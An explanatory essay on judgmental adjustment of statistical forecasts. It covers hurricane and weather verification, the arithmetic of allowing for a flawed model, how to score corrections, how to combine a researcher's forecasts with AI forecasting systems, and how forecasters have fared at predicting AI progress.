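Human forecasters have lost their advantage over the best automated forecasts. The improvement they made to temperature guidance shrank over 30 years, although it recovered to about 5% in the later years, after they began weighting several models. By 2012 an automated combination of models, corrected for its usual biases, predicted heavy rain about as well as they did. For temperatures five to seven days ahead, a bias-corrected set of European forecasts was significantly better than theirs. Software was now correcting for a model's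 tendency to run too warm or too dry, which had been part of the forecasters' job.

The same change has happened more recently in hurricane forecasting. The US National Hurricane Center first used AI models in its live forecasts in 2025. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compared the official forecasts with several models on the same cases. The official two-day forecasts of Atlantic storms' positions were off by 49.2 nautical miles on average, compared with 41.4 for Google DeepMind's model. The official forecasts were more accurate than nearly all the other models, and slightly more accurate than DeepMind's at five days.

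Copying DeepMind's model would therefore have cut the two-day error by about 16%. But nobody could have known at the start of the season that a new model would be the best one, and forecasts from some AI models did not always arrive in time to use. By the following year, the past performance of DeepMind's model was known. In September 2026, Lowry (2026) reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that it was again beating the official track forecasts in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. Meszaros (2026) reported in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that when Hurricane Isaias formed that October, conventional models first predicted a path towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle.

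People kept an advantage in predicting rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day. From 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts correctly predicted more of these episodes than the models did. Most of that period came before the Center began using AI models, so this advantage may disappear too.

Fildes and colleagues cite three studies from 1990 to 1993 in which experts improved statistical forecasts of the economy by adjusting them for special events. This evidence is older, so a researcher can't assume that the same adjustments would improve a current model.

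### Three kinds of correction

A forecaster can correct a model's output in three ways, depending on what is wrong with it.

- Shift the centre when a named cause will push the outcome in a known direction. Suppose software forecasts sales of 600 units and does not take account of a coming promotion. If similar promotions have usually raised sales by 20%, the corrected forecast is 720. For a yes-or-no question, the equivalent is to multiply the odds by a factor for the new fact.
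- Widen the range when the model's central forecasts are reasonable but outcomes fall outside its ranges too often. The forecaster leaves the 600 alone and replaces a range of 550 to 650 with, say, 500 to 700.
- Allow for the model being wrong when it may contain a flaw that nobody has found. The forecaster mixes the model's probability with the probability they would give if the model turned out to be useless.

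Past errors are a good guide to how wide a forecast's range should be. The Hurricane Center draws a circle around each point on a storm's predicted track, large enough to contain two-thirds of the Center's forecast errors over the previous five years. For the Atlantic in 2026, the circle for two days ahead has a radius of 62 nautical miles, 5 less than the year before. The Center doesn't have to list everything that could go wrong with a forecast, because the old errors already reflect it.

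Widening a forecast's range can change a probability even if the central estimate stays the same. Suppose a model forecasts a value of 100, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 10. The chance of exceeding 123.3 is then 1%. If past errors show that the standard deviation should be 12.3, the chance rises to 2.9%.

### Allowing for a flawed model

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, the probability a forecaster needs is:

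P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a model puts the chance of an event at 1%. The forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is seriously flawed, and that the event would then have a 20% chance. The corrected forecast is:

0.01 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.009 + 0.020 = 0.029

The answer is 2.9%, almost three times the model's 1%, and about two-thirds of it comes from the possibility that the model is flawed. Checking the model for errors could therefore change the answer much more than refining the 1% to 0.8%, which would barely affect it.

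The same flaw matters much less for a forecast in the middle of the scale. If the model gives the bill 30%, and the researcher would give it 25% if the model were flawed, a 10% chance of a flaw lowers the forecast only to 29.5%. The correction raises forecasts near 0% and lowers forecasts near 100%. If a model gives an event 99%, and the event would have an 80% chance if the model were flawed, a 10% chance of a flaw lowers the forecast to 97.1%.

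When a model's probability is close to zero, doubt about the model pushes the forecast up, because almost any alternative is higher. Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, such doubt could move a forecast either way.

Both added numbers are judgments. To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. If a forecaster thinks these have a 99%, 93% and 98% chance of being adequate, the chance that all three are adequate is 0.99 × 0.93 × 0.98 = 0.90, which leaves a 10% chance of a flaw. Calculation errors are common. Ord and colleagues cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in roughly 11% of statistical results, and audits that found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets. These rates are too high to use directly as the chance of a flaw, because a flaw here has to be serious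 enough to make the model's probability useless, and most such errors would barely change a forecast.

The other number, 20% in the example, should be the probability the forecaster would give without the model, such as a base rate. Using a worst-case guess instead makes the corrected forecast too high. If the forecaster would say 2% without the model, the corrected forecast is only 1.1%.

This allowance covers unknown flaws. When a forecaster finds a specific fault, or a fact as decisive as Meehl's broken leg, they should correct the forecast for it directly.

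A second argument can reduce the allowance for error if it is independent of the first. Two models that use the same data and assumptions can share a flaw, so their agreement is much less reassuring.

### Correcting twice for one uncertainty

Widening the range and allowing for a flawed model often deal with the same problem. In the example with the normal distribution, past errors raised the chance of exceeding 123.3 from 1% to 2.9%. Some of those errors probably happened because the model was flawed. If the forecaster now adds a 10% chance of a flaw, with a 20% chance of the event in that case, the result is:

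0.029 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 4.6%

If a forecast's range is already based on the model's past errors, adding an allowance for model failure counts those failures twice. The same mistake can happen when several people work on a forecast. For example, a modeller might widen the range to be safe, a reviewer might widen it again, and the person who publishes it might move the probability closer to 50% because models tend to be overconfident.

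To avoid this, forecasters should write down which uncertainty each correction covers. If the range comes from the model's actual errors on new cases, they don't need to widen it for the kinds of failure those cases included. If the range reflects only random variation inside the model, it is reasonable to widen it to allow for the model's flaws. It also makes sense to widen the range for a failure that could not have appeared in the record, such as one caused by a change in the legislature's rules.

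A good record at extreme probabilities can replace the allowance, but only if it covers many cases. If a model has given 100 independent events a 1% chance and none has happened, the true chance of each could still be higher. At 2.9%, for example, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none. A hundred cases are therefore only moderate evidence that the 1% needs no correction.

### A record of every correction

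Forecasters can't learn which of their corrections help unless they keep a record. In a survey that Fildes and Goodwin describe, 69% of companies claimed to record the reasons for their changes. But none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. Three had software with a place for notes, but staff wrote notes so irregularly that they could not use them to explain their own past changes.

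For each question, the researcher should record the first estimate, the model's forecast, the adjustment and the reason for it, the final forecast, and the outcome. Here are four invented entries.

| Bill | First estimate | Model | Adjustment and reason | Final | Outcome | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 60% | 30% | Odds doubled: leaders agreed to hold a vote | 46% | Passed | +0.198 |
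| Tax | 35% | 50% | Odds halved: main sponsor withdrew | 33% | Failed | +0.141 |
| Transport | 55% | 40% | Up 10 points: mood seems favourable | 50% | Failed | −0.090 |
| Energy | 20% | 15% | None | 15% | Failed | 0 |

The last column is the model's Brier score on that question minus the final forecast's score. The average of this column over many questions is the forecast value added in Brier points. The comparison is fair only if both forecasts cover the same questions and the researcher had the latest version of the model's output. If the output was a month old, the researcher could have beaten it because of newer information rather than better judgment.

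The researcher can also calculate how a simple average of the first estimate and the model's forecast would have scored on each question. If the average does better than the adjusted forecasts, the researcher should use the average instead of adjusting the model's forecast.

For quantities such as sales, Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin, in *Do 'big losses' in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts' behaviour?*, propose a simple score for each change:

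β = (final forecast − model's forecast) / (outcome − model's forecast)

A score of 1 is perfect. A score between 0 and 2 means the change improved the forecast, a negative score means it went in the wrong direction, and a score above 2 means it overshot the outcome by enough to make the forecast worse. If a model forecasts 600 units, the forecaster raises this to 650 and the company sells 580, the score β is 50/(−20) = −2.5. Petropoulos and colleagues call anything below −1 or above 3 a "big loss", and such cases deserve a review. The score is less useful for yes-or-no questions because the outcome is always 0 or 1, so a probability can never overshoot it.

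### How many questions the test needs

The average gain across the four bills is 0.062, which could easily be luck. To judge a longer record, the researcher divides the standard deviation of the gains by the square root of the number of questions. This gives the standard error, which is how far the average gain typically differs from its true value by chance. An average two standard errors above zero is reasonable evidence of a real gain, because luck alone would produce one that high only about 2% of the time.

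Suppose the corrections improve the Brier score by 0.005 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The average reaches two standard errors when:

0.005 = 2 × 0.05 / √n, so √n = 20 and n = 400

At one corrected forecast a week, that takes nearly eight years. Even then, a researcher whose true gain is 0.005 has about an even chance of passing the test, because the measured average gain is as likely to fall below 0.005 as above it. The researcher would need about 800 questions to have an 80% chance of passing.

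Larger corrections are much easier to test. The next table assumes that every correction is exactly right and that the true chance of each event is about 50%. A correction of size a then gains a² on average, with a standard deviation of a, so testing it takes 4/a² questions.

| Size of each correction | Average gain | Standard deviation | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 1,600 |
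| 10 points | 0.01 | 0.10 | 400 |
| 20 points | 0.04 | 0.20 | 100 |
| 30 points | 0.09 | 0.30 | 44 |

Real corrections are never all the right size, so checking them takes more questions than this. It also takes more if the outcomes are connected, since twenty bills that all depend on the same election provide much less evidence than twenty unrelated ones. Questions where the researcher didn't correct the model don't count towards the total, because their gain is always zero.

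A shorter record can still show whether one kind of reason for correcting the model is useful. Suppose the model gave each of 20 bills about a 30% chance of passing, and the researcher raised those forecasts because leaders had agreed to hold a vote. If the agreements added no information and the model was well calibrated, about 6 of the bills should pass. If 12 pass, the agreements almost certainly mattered, because 12 or more would pass by chance only about once in 200 times. If 6 pass, the researcher has no evidence for the reason and should stop using it until more results come in.

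The test applies only to the model the researcher was correcting. A researcher who refits the regression or switches to a better one should start a new count, because the new model may already include what the old corrections added.

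## Using an AI system's forecast alongside your own

A researcher can also ask an AI system the question about the bill and get a probability within minutes. The system's language model differs from the regression in ways that affect how the researcher should use its forecast.

### How a language model differs from a regression

The regression uses a fixed list of facts, and the researcher knows what is on it. A language model is trained on a vast amount of text, and many forecasting systems also let it search the web. If party leaders agreed yesterday to hold a vote, the regression won't include that news, but the AI system will probably find the same article the researcher read. The researcher therefore has less information to add to an AI system's forecast than to a regression's. Treating the researcher's and the AI system's opinions as separate evidence would count the shared article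 twice, as with the radiologists who looked at the same X-rays as the AI.

A search can also turn up other people's forecasts, such as betting odds on the bill. The AI system's forecast then partly reflects those odds, and a researcher who has looked at the same odds will count them twice when combining that forecast with their own.

An AI system's forecast can also depend on how the question is worded. A candidate's chance of winning by at least five points cannot be higher than their chance of winning by at least one, but AI systems usually answer such questions separately and often break this rule. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested a system that combined GPT-5.1 with a news search. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite should have added up to 100%, but the average squared error in the sum was 0.047, or a gap of roughly 22 percentage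 points.

Averaging ten runs of the same system improved its Brier score by 6.6%. Yuan and colleagues achieved a gain of 9.3% by training a second language model to reconcile the forecasts for related questions, using the reasoning behind them. Without the reasoning, the gain was only 2.7%, so the reasoning contained information that the probabilities did not.

Repeated runs reduce random variation, but they can't remove a mistake that the model makes every time. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) describes an experiment in which groups of three language models forecast 202 questions, then read each other's forecasts and reasoning and revised their own. Groups of three identical models did not improve. Groups with one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reduced their error by about 4% when all three had the same background information. A researcher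 who wants a second AI opinion should therefore get it from a different developer's model.

Language models are less useful for extending a series of numbers. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), found no clear evidence that language models do this better than specialised models. It cites a study in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left accuracy unchanged or improved it.

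### How accurate AI forecasters are now

The best AI forecasting systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters. The clearest evidence comes from Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for AI systems ("bots") and gives some of the same questions to a team of ten professional forecasters. It hides the professionals' forecasts so the bots cannot copy them. In the table, a score of 0 means the bots and the professionals did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

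| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The last figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026). A gap that small could easily be chance (p = 0.935).

These scores are for a team that pools the ten best bots, and a single bot is usually weaker. In spring 2026 the best single bot scored −4.5. Nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot that spring, but by summer only four did. A pool of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.1, so adding more bots did not help.

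ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and the other half are about data series such as economic statistics. Superforecasters still ranked first in early 2026, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. By July, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from them, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions.

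Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this comparison uses superforecasters' predictions from a single round in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. The Metaculus results avoid this problem because both teams forecast the same questions in the same season.

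A researcher using an ordinary chatbot should expect somewhat less accuracy than the leading forecasting systems provide. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) notes that those systems mostly come from specialised start-ups, and estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind. He adds that nobody yet knows how well AI systems answer conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

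### How much of the score comes from the market price

Accuracy on a benchmark does not show how much an AI system would add to an existing forecast. For each market question, ForecastBench gives forecasters, including the superforecasters, the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated the score a forecaster would get by submitting that price unchanged. Higher scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 50.

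| Forecaster | Score on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The baseline models lack the search tools that outside entrants may use. They did little better than answering 50% to every question when they weren't shown the market price, and when they were shown it, they still would have done better by copying it.

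Dominus also compared 527 entries with the market price on the day forecasts were due. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters showed good evidence of beating it, and even that evidence disappears after correcting for running 527 tests. Dominus argues that these two deserve a separate test because other people had singled them out beforehand, and they pass it.

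An AI system can have an excellent score and still add very little information to the market price. If its forecast is within a point or two of the market's, following it amounts to following the market.

### When a less accurate AI forecast still helps

*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) tests what language models add, using 4,974 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes. Each question had an outside forecast from a prediction market (2,941 questions), a forecasting crowd (1,513) or an average of simple statistical models (520). Four language models then forecast the answer to every question from its wording, its resolution rules and the date. They could not search the web or see the outside forecast.

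For each question, Tiwari and colleagues estimated how much weight each forecast should get, using only questions with outcomes already known by that date. They estimated one set of weights from all the questions and a separate set for each of the nine question sources, then mixed the two. With 50 resolved questions from a source, the two sets counted equally. With 200, the source's own weights counted for 80%. Finally, they corrected the combined forecasts for past miscalibration. They corrected the outside forecasts in a similar way, so that the combination would not score better just because it was better calibrated.

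| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Best single language model | 0.0946 |
| Best combination of language models only | 0.0873 |
| Outside forecast | 0.0757 |
| Outside forecast combined with the language models | 0.0732 |

The best language model's error was 25% higher than the outside forecast's, but combining the outside forecast with the language models' forecasts reduced its error by 3.35% (95% confidence interval 1.80% to 4.90%). A weaker forecaster can help if its forecasts tend to differ from the stronger one's in the direction of the outcome. The corrections are usually small. In one of the analyses, the language models had a combined weight of 0.13, which would move a crowd's forecast from 70% to 68% if the models' forecast was 55%.

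The gain varied by source. It was clear on Manifold, a play-money market, and on the crowd platform INFER. On Polymarket, where people bet real money, it was only 0.0004 and could have been zero. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) also reports almost no gain for newer models and busy markets. The combination cut the error by 2.7% on the questions with statistical forecasts, which most resemble the researcher's regression. That gain was clear for economic series but close to zero for share prices and weather.

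Tiwari and colleagues also ranked the market and crowd questions by number of participants or trading volume, then divided them into four equal groups. The gains in the table come from a simpler method that uses one weight per group and was tested on later questions.

| Participation | Weight on the language models | Gain in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 0.20 | 0.0020 |
| Second quarter | 0.15 | 0.0013 |
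| Third quarter | 0.08 | 0.0007 |
| Highest quarter | 0.03 | 0.0001 |

Larger crowds may already have most of the information that a language model can offer. Questions that attract large crowds may also differ in other ways, so the pattern doesn't prove that crowd size is the cause.

In another test, the language models saw the outside forecast before giving their own. Their Brier score improved from 0.1017 to 0.0979, and their average distance from the outside forecast shrank from 12.6 percentage points to 7.2. But the most they could add to the outside forecast fell by more than half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072.

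A language model's stated confidence did not predict when it would beat the outside forecast. The confidence measure scored between 0.46 and 0.50 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, while a measure based on past results scored 0.68. Researchers should therefore use a record of past forecasts to decide how much weight to give an AI system's forecast, and not give it more weight because the system sounds sure.

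The evidence for the overall gain is inconclusive. On a later set of 1,173 questions, the improvement was 0.0023, close to the original 0.0025, but the confidence interval included zero (−0.0004 to 0.0049). The language models were also small and old, with training data that ended by mid-2024. They made their forecasts after the events, and Tiwari and colleagues could not rule out that some outcomes had appeared in the training data. Current systems with web search are much more accurate, but they also draw on the same news as the crowd, so they could add either more or less than these models did.

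### People who forecast with AI help

All these combinations used a formula, but people who consult an AI system while they forecast may use its answer quite differently. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) describes a small pilot study in Berkeley, California, in which 78 students and other adults worked in teams of three to forecast live Polymarket questions. Each person gave their own probability. Twelve teams worked unaided, and 14 used one of four language models. Ming afterwards sorted the AI users into three groups by how they had worked.

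| Forecaster | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket price | – | 0.035 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 0.055 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |

The best group's average error was slightly higher than the market's, although Ming describes the group as matching or beating the market. The average score across all 42 AI users works out to 0.136, a little better than the unaided forecasters and far worse than the AI models alone. Even the people who mostly adopted the AI's answer did worse than the weakest of the four models, which scored 0.071, so they probably did not copy the answer faithfully.

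The nine people in the last row started with a guess, used the AI to confirm it, and did worse than if they had answered 50% every time. A researcher who averages two separate forecasts also starts with their own estimate, but has to move toward the AI's forecast when the two disagree. The study cannot show that how people used the AI caused the difference in their results, because two of the groups had only nine people each and Ming defined the groups only after watching people work. The best group also scored higher on curiosity and intellectual humility, which may explain some of its success.

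The average result fits the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which human-AI pairs usually did worse than the better of the two alone. When the AI is the better forecaster, the pair falls further behind it each time the user overrules it without good reason.

### Bringing in a second person

One way to avoid this is to keep the two judgments apart until both are final. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, propose a simple rule for yes-or-no decisions:

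1. A person and an AI system decide independently.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person decides.

Suppose each person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The first person and the AI are both right in 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5% of cases. They disagree in 40%, and the second person settles 70% of those correctly, which adds 28 percentage points. The rule is right 80.5% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a majority vote of three people and 75% for the AI alone. It needs an average of 1.4 people per decision, while a majority vote needs 2.4 even if the third person votes only when the first two disagree.

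The advantage disappears if the AI is much better than the people. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the rule is right only 86.8% of the time, because the second person sometimes overrules a correct AI. In this example, the AI alone does better once its accuracy passes about 84%. The rule also loses its advantage if the person and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, because they then agree on wrong answers and nobody checks those answers.

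Berger and colleagues tested the rule on six existing datasets, two of them on geopolitical forecasting. It was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions.

The rule produces a decision rather than a probability, but a researcher can use the same idea to decide when to ask for help. If the researcher's forecast and the AI's are within ten percentage points, the researcher can combine them. If they are further apart, it's worth asking a colleague who has seen neither forecast.

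### A procedure for using an AI forecast

1. Record your own estimate, your reasons and the weight you will use, as with any model.
2. Give the AI system the question, the exact resolution rules and the date. Leave out your estimate, the regression's output and any market price, and tell it not to look up other people's forecasts.
3. Ask in several new conversations, with different wordings. Ask at least once for the chance that the bill fails, subtract that answer from 100%, and average the results.
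4. Ask for the evidence behind the forecast, with sources. Check whether the sources include betting odds or published forecasts.
5. Compare this evidence with your own list of reasons. If it includes a fact you did not know, check the fact at its source and revise your own forecast for it.
6. Combine the two forecasts with the weight you chose, and record every number.

The fifth step has to come before the sixth. Suppose the researcher started from the regression's 30%, doubled the odds because of the leaders' agreement, and reached 46%. The AI's forecast is 40%, based partly on the agreement, which the researcher has already used, and on a delay in the official estimate of the bill's cost, which the researcher didn't know about. After confirming the delay, the researcher judges that it should cut the odds by a third, which lowers their own forecast to 36%. The average of 36% and the AI's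 40% is 38%.

If the researcher had averaged first, they would have got 43%. Cutting those odds by a third would then have given 33%, which is too low because the AI's 40% already reflected the delay.

For a researcher who has no scored record and uses a strong AI system with web search, a reasonable default is to weight their own forecast and the AI's equally. The best bots now forecast as well as professionals, and few researchers do, so the AI should get more than half the weight on questions that depend mainly on public news. It should get less when the researcher has private information, such as from a conversation with a bill's sponsor. If the AI's forecast is being combined with the price in a busy market instead of the researcher's own forecast, the AI should get hardly any weight.

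The right weight to give an AI system's forecasts changes quickly. The Metaculus bot team's score rose from −20.0 to −1.3 in about a year, so a weight based on its mid-2025 results would have been far too low by the following spring.

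## Forecasting AI progress, where the models are themselves built on judgment

Forecasters have often underestimated how quickly AI systems would improve. AI progress is also hard to model, because there is much less data than the several hundred past bills used to fit a regression. Modellers extend a few years of test scores into the future and fill the gaps with guesses. Researchers who check their intuition against such a model are therefore partly checking it against other people's intuitions.

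### How forecasts of AI progress turned out

In 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked about dangers from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose outcomes are now known. Both groups had given low probabilities to the results that AI systems later achieved on four tests.

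| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' probabilities average 9.7% and the experts' average 24.6%. If the superforecasters' probabilities were right and the four results were unrelated, all four would occur together about once in 32,000 times. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so the table is closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. If the results always occurred together, the chance of all four, by the superforecasters' figures, could be as high as 2.3%, the lowest of their four probabilities.

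Across the full set of questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, even though the experts did better on AI. On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. The median expert forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster forecast $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts had also expected faster progress than the superforecasters on AI, where it made their forecasts more accurate.

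In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began regularly surveying a new group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how the members' views changed over nine months. They rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which narrowed the gap between the two groups by about half.

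Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts by several groups. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd expected faster progress than most people, but still greatly underestimated it in two of his five formal forecasts. In one, he forecast that AI systems would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

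Few forecasters expected AI to solve famous open problems so soon. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, the median AI researcher expected this around 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. If the solution is correct, the panel's forecast has a Brier score of 0.16 and Todd's has a score of 0.86, but this doesn't show that the panel forecast better, because the two questions had different deadlines.

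Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts from one survey with scores at the end of 2025. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, close to the result of 40.7%, but forecasters underestimated the score on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, predicting 62% when the result was 82%. Recent information made a large difference. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that some people answered the FrontierMath question before OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%. That score, a year before the end of 2025, was already above their median forecast for that date. People who answered after the announcement gave much higher forecasts.

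Most forecasters were also right that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now. They mainly underestimated how well AI systems would do on tests and how much money AI companies would earn.

### Which trend is the model?

Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Even the median of all the forecasts, which was much more accurate than a typical individual's, did not clearly beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. AI test scores fit neither description, and a forecast of no change would have done very badly on them. The result covers all 38 questions, so it is weak evidence about how well the trend rule predicts AI progress.

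A forecaster who wants to follow the trend in AI first has to choose one. METR, a research group, measures the "time horizon" of AI systems, meaning the length of coding task, in human working time, that they can complete with a given rate of success. From 2019 to 2025 this horizon doubled about every seven months, but in the last part of that period it doubled about every four. When the expert panel began its survey on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours, and 8.4 months of the year remained. The two trends give different forecasts for the end of the year:

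- Slower trend: 1.5 × 2^(8.4/7) = 3.4 hours
- Faster trend: 1.5 × 2^(8.4/4) = 6.4 hours

The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, almost exactly what the slower trend implies. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd had forecast 6 hours, close to the faster trend.

The panel was more cautious about longer tasks. Going from 1.5 hours to 8 takes 2.4 doublings, so even the slower trend would reach 8 hours in about September 2027. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030. They seem to have expected progress to slow. Participants in the 2022 tournament had given the same reason for low forecasts of AI efficiency. In comments that Hadshar collected, one team wrote that such high rates of improvement "usually revert to the mean".

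A slowdown is possible, but a forecaster who predicts one is adjusting the trend and needs to state a cause, such as a limit on chips, money or data. Fast trends tend to slow, but a forecaster can use this as a base rate only after counting how often comparable trends slowed within a year or two.

In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the two trends, and progress then followed the faster one. Forecasting a midpoint was reasonable given that uncertainty, and its failure here does not show otherwise. All the forecasts covered the same 18 months and depended on the same underlying rate of progress, so they amount to very few independent tests.

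He also blames a mistake about scale. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who expects the next step to add another two percentage points has unknowingly switched to a linear model.

### Did models do better, or only optimists?

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, helps separate the two explanations because it combined formal models with an expectation of very fast progress. In the scenario, AI fully automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent within the year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised the figure to about 75% in July 2026, after more data had arrived.

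The result depends on how the predictions are averaged. Grouping them into categories before averaging put progress at 58% to 66% of the predicted pace. Counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, although the two authors consider this a worse measure. But the scenario was too slow in one respect, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

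A forecast that used a formal model was mostly too fast, while most forecasts by judgment were too slow. AI company leaders made small errors in the same direction as the scenario's. Accuracy depended more on how fast people expected progress to be than on whether they used a model. But expecting fast progress is not a method, and it also produced the bad forecasts about hydrogen.

Older models have a mixed record. Several early forecasters estimated the computing power of the human brain and predicted when computers would match it. In 1988 Hans Moravec forecast human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, and later changed the date to 2040. In about 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg forecast the late 2020s, which now looks far-sighted. A later model by Tom Davidson first gave 2040. Updating its figures for computing power and algorithms moved the forecast about ten years earlier, to the late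 2020s or early 2030s.

The AI Futures Project's best guess is that extrapolating trends has a better record than intuition alone. This is plausible, but people are more likely to remember the early forecasts that turned out well. A trend is a good starting point for a forecast about AI, but the forecast's range should be wide enough to include the other trends that fit the same data.

### Where the guesses enter the AI Futures Model

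The AI Futures Model estimates when AI systems will reach several milestones. The first is an "Automated Coder", a system that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. In the December 2025 version, the calculation has four steps:

1. Measure how METR's time horizon has grown with "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms.
2. Guess how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need, and work out how much effective compute that requires.
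3. Project the growth of effective compute, allowing for limits on chips and staff and for the help that AI systems give to AI research.
4. Repeat the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

Later stages cover "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, and then the path to superintelligence.

METR's measurements support the first step, but the second is mostly a guess. Daniel Kokotajlo is unsure whether a horizon of one month would be enough or one of 100 years would be needed. The next table shows how much this matters, starting from a horizon of 3 hours and assuming steady doubling and 2,000 working hours in a year.

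| Horizon needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.9 years | 3.4 years |
| 100 years | 5.3 years | 9.3 years |

By default, the model assumes that each doubling of the time horizon comes sooner than the last, because an AI system that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. Kokotajlo prefers this version on theoretical grounds. Switching to steady doubling, with his other inputs unchanged, delays the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. Steady doubling at the recent rate of once every four months gives 2030.

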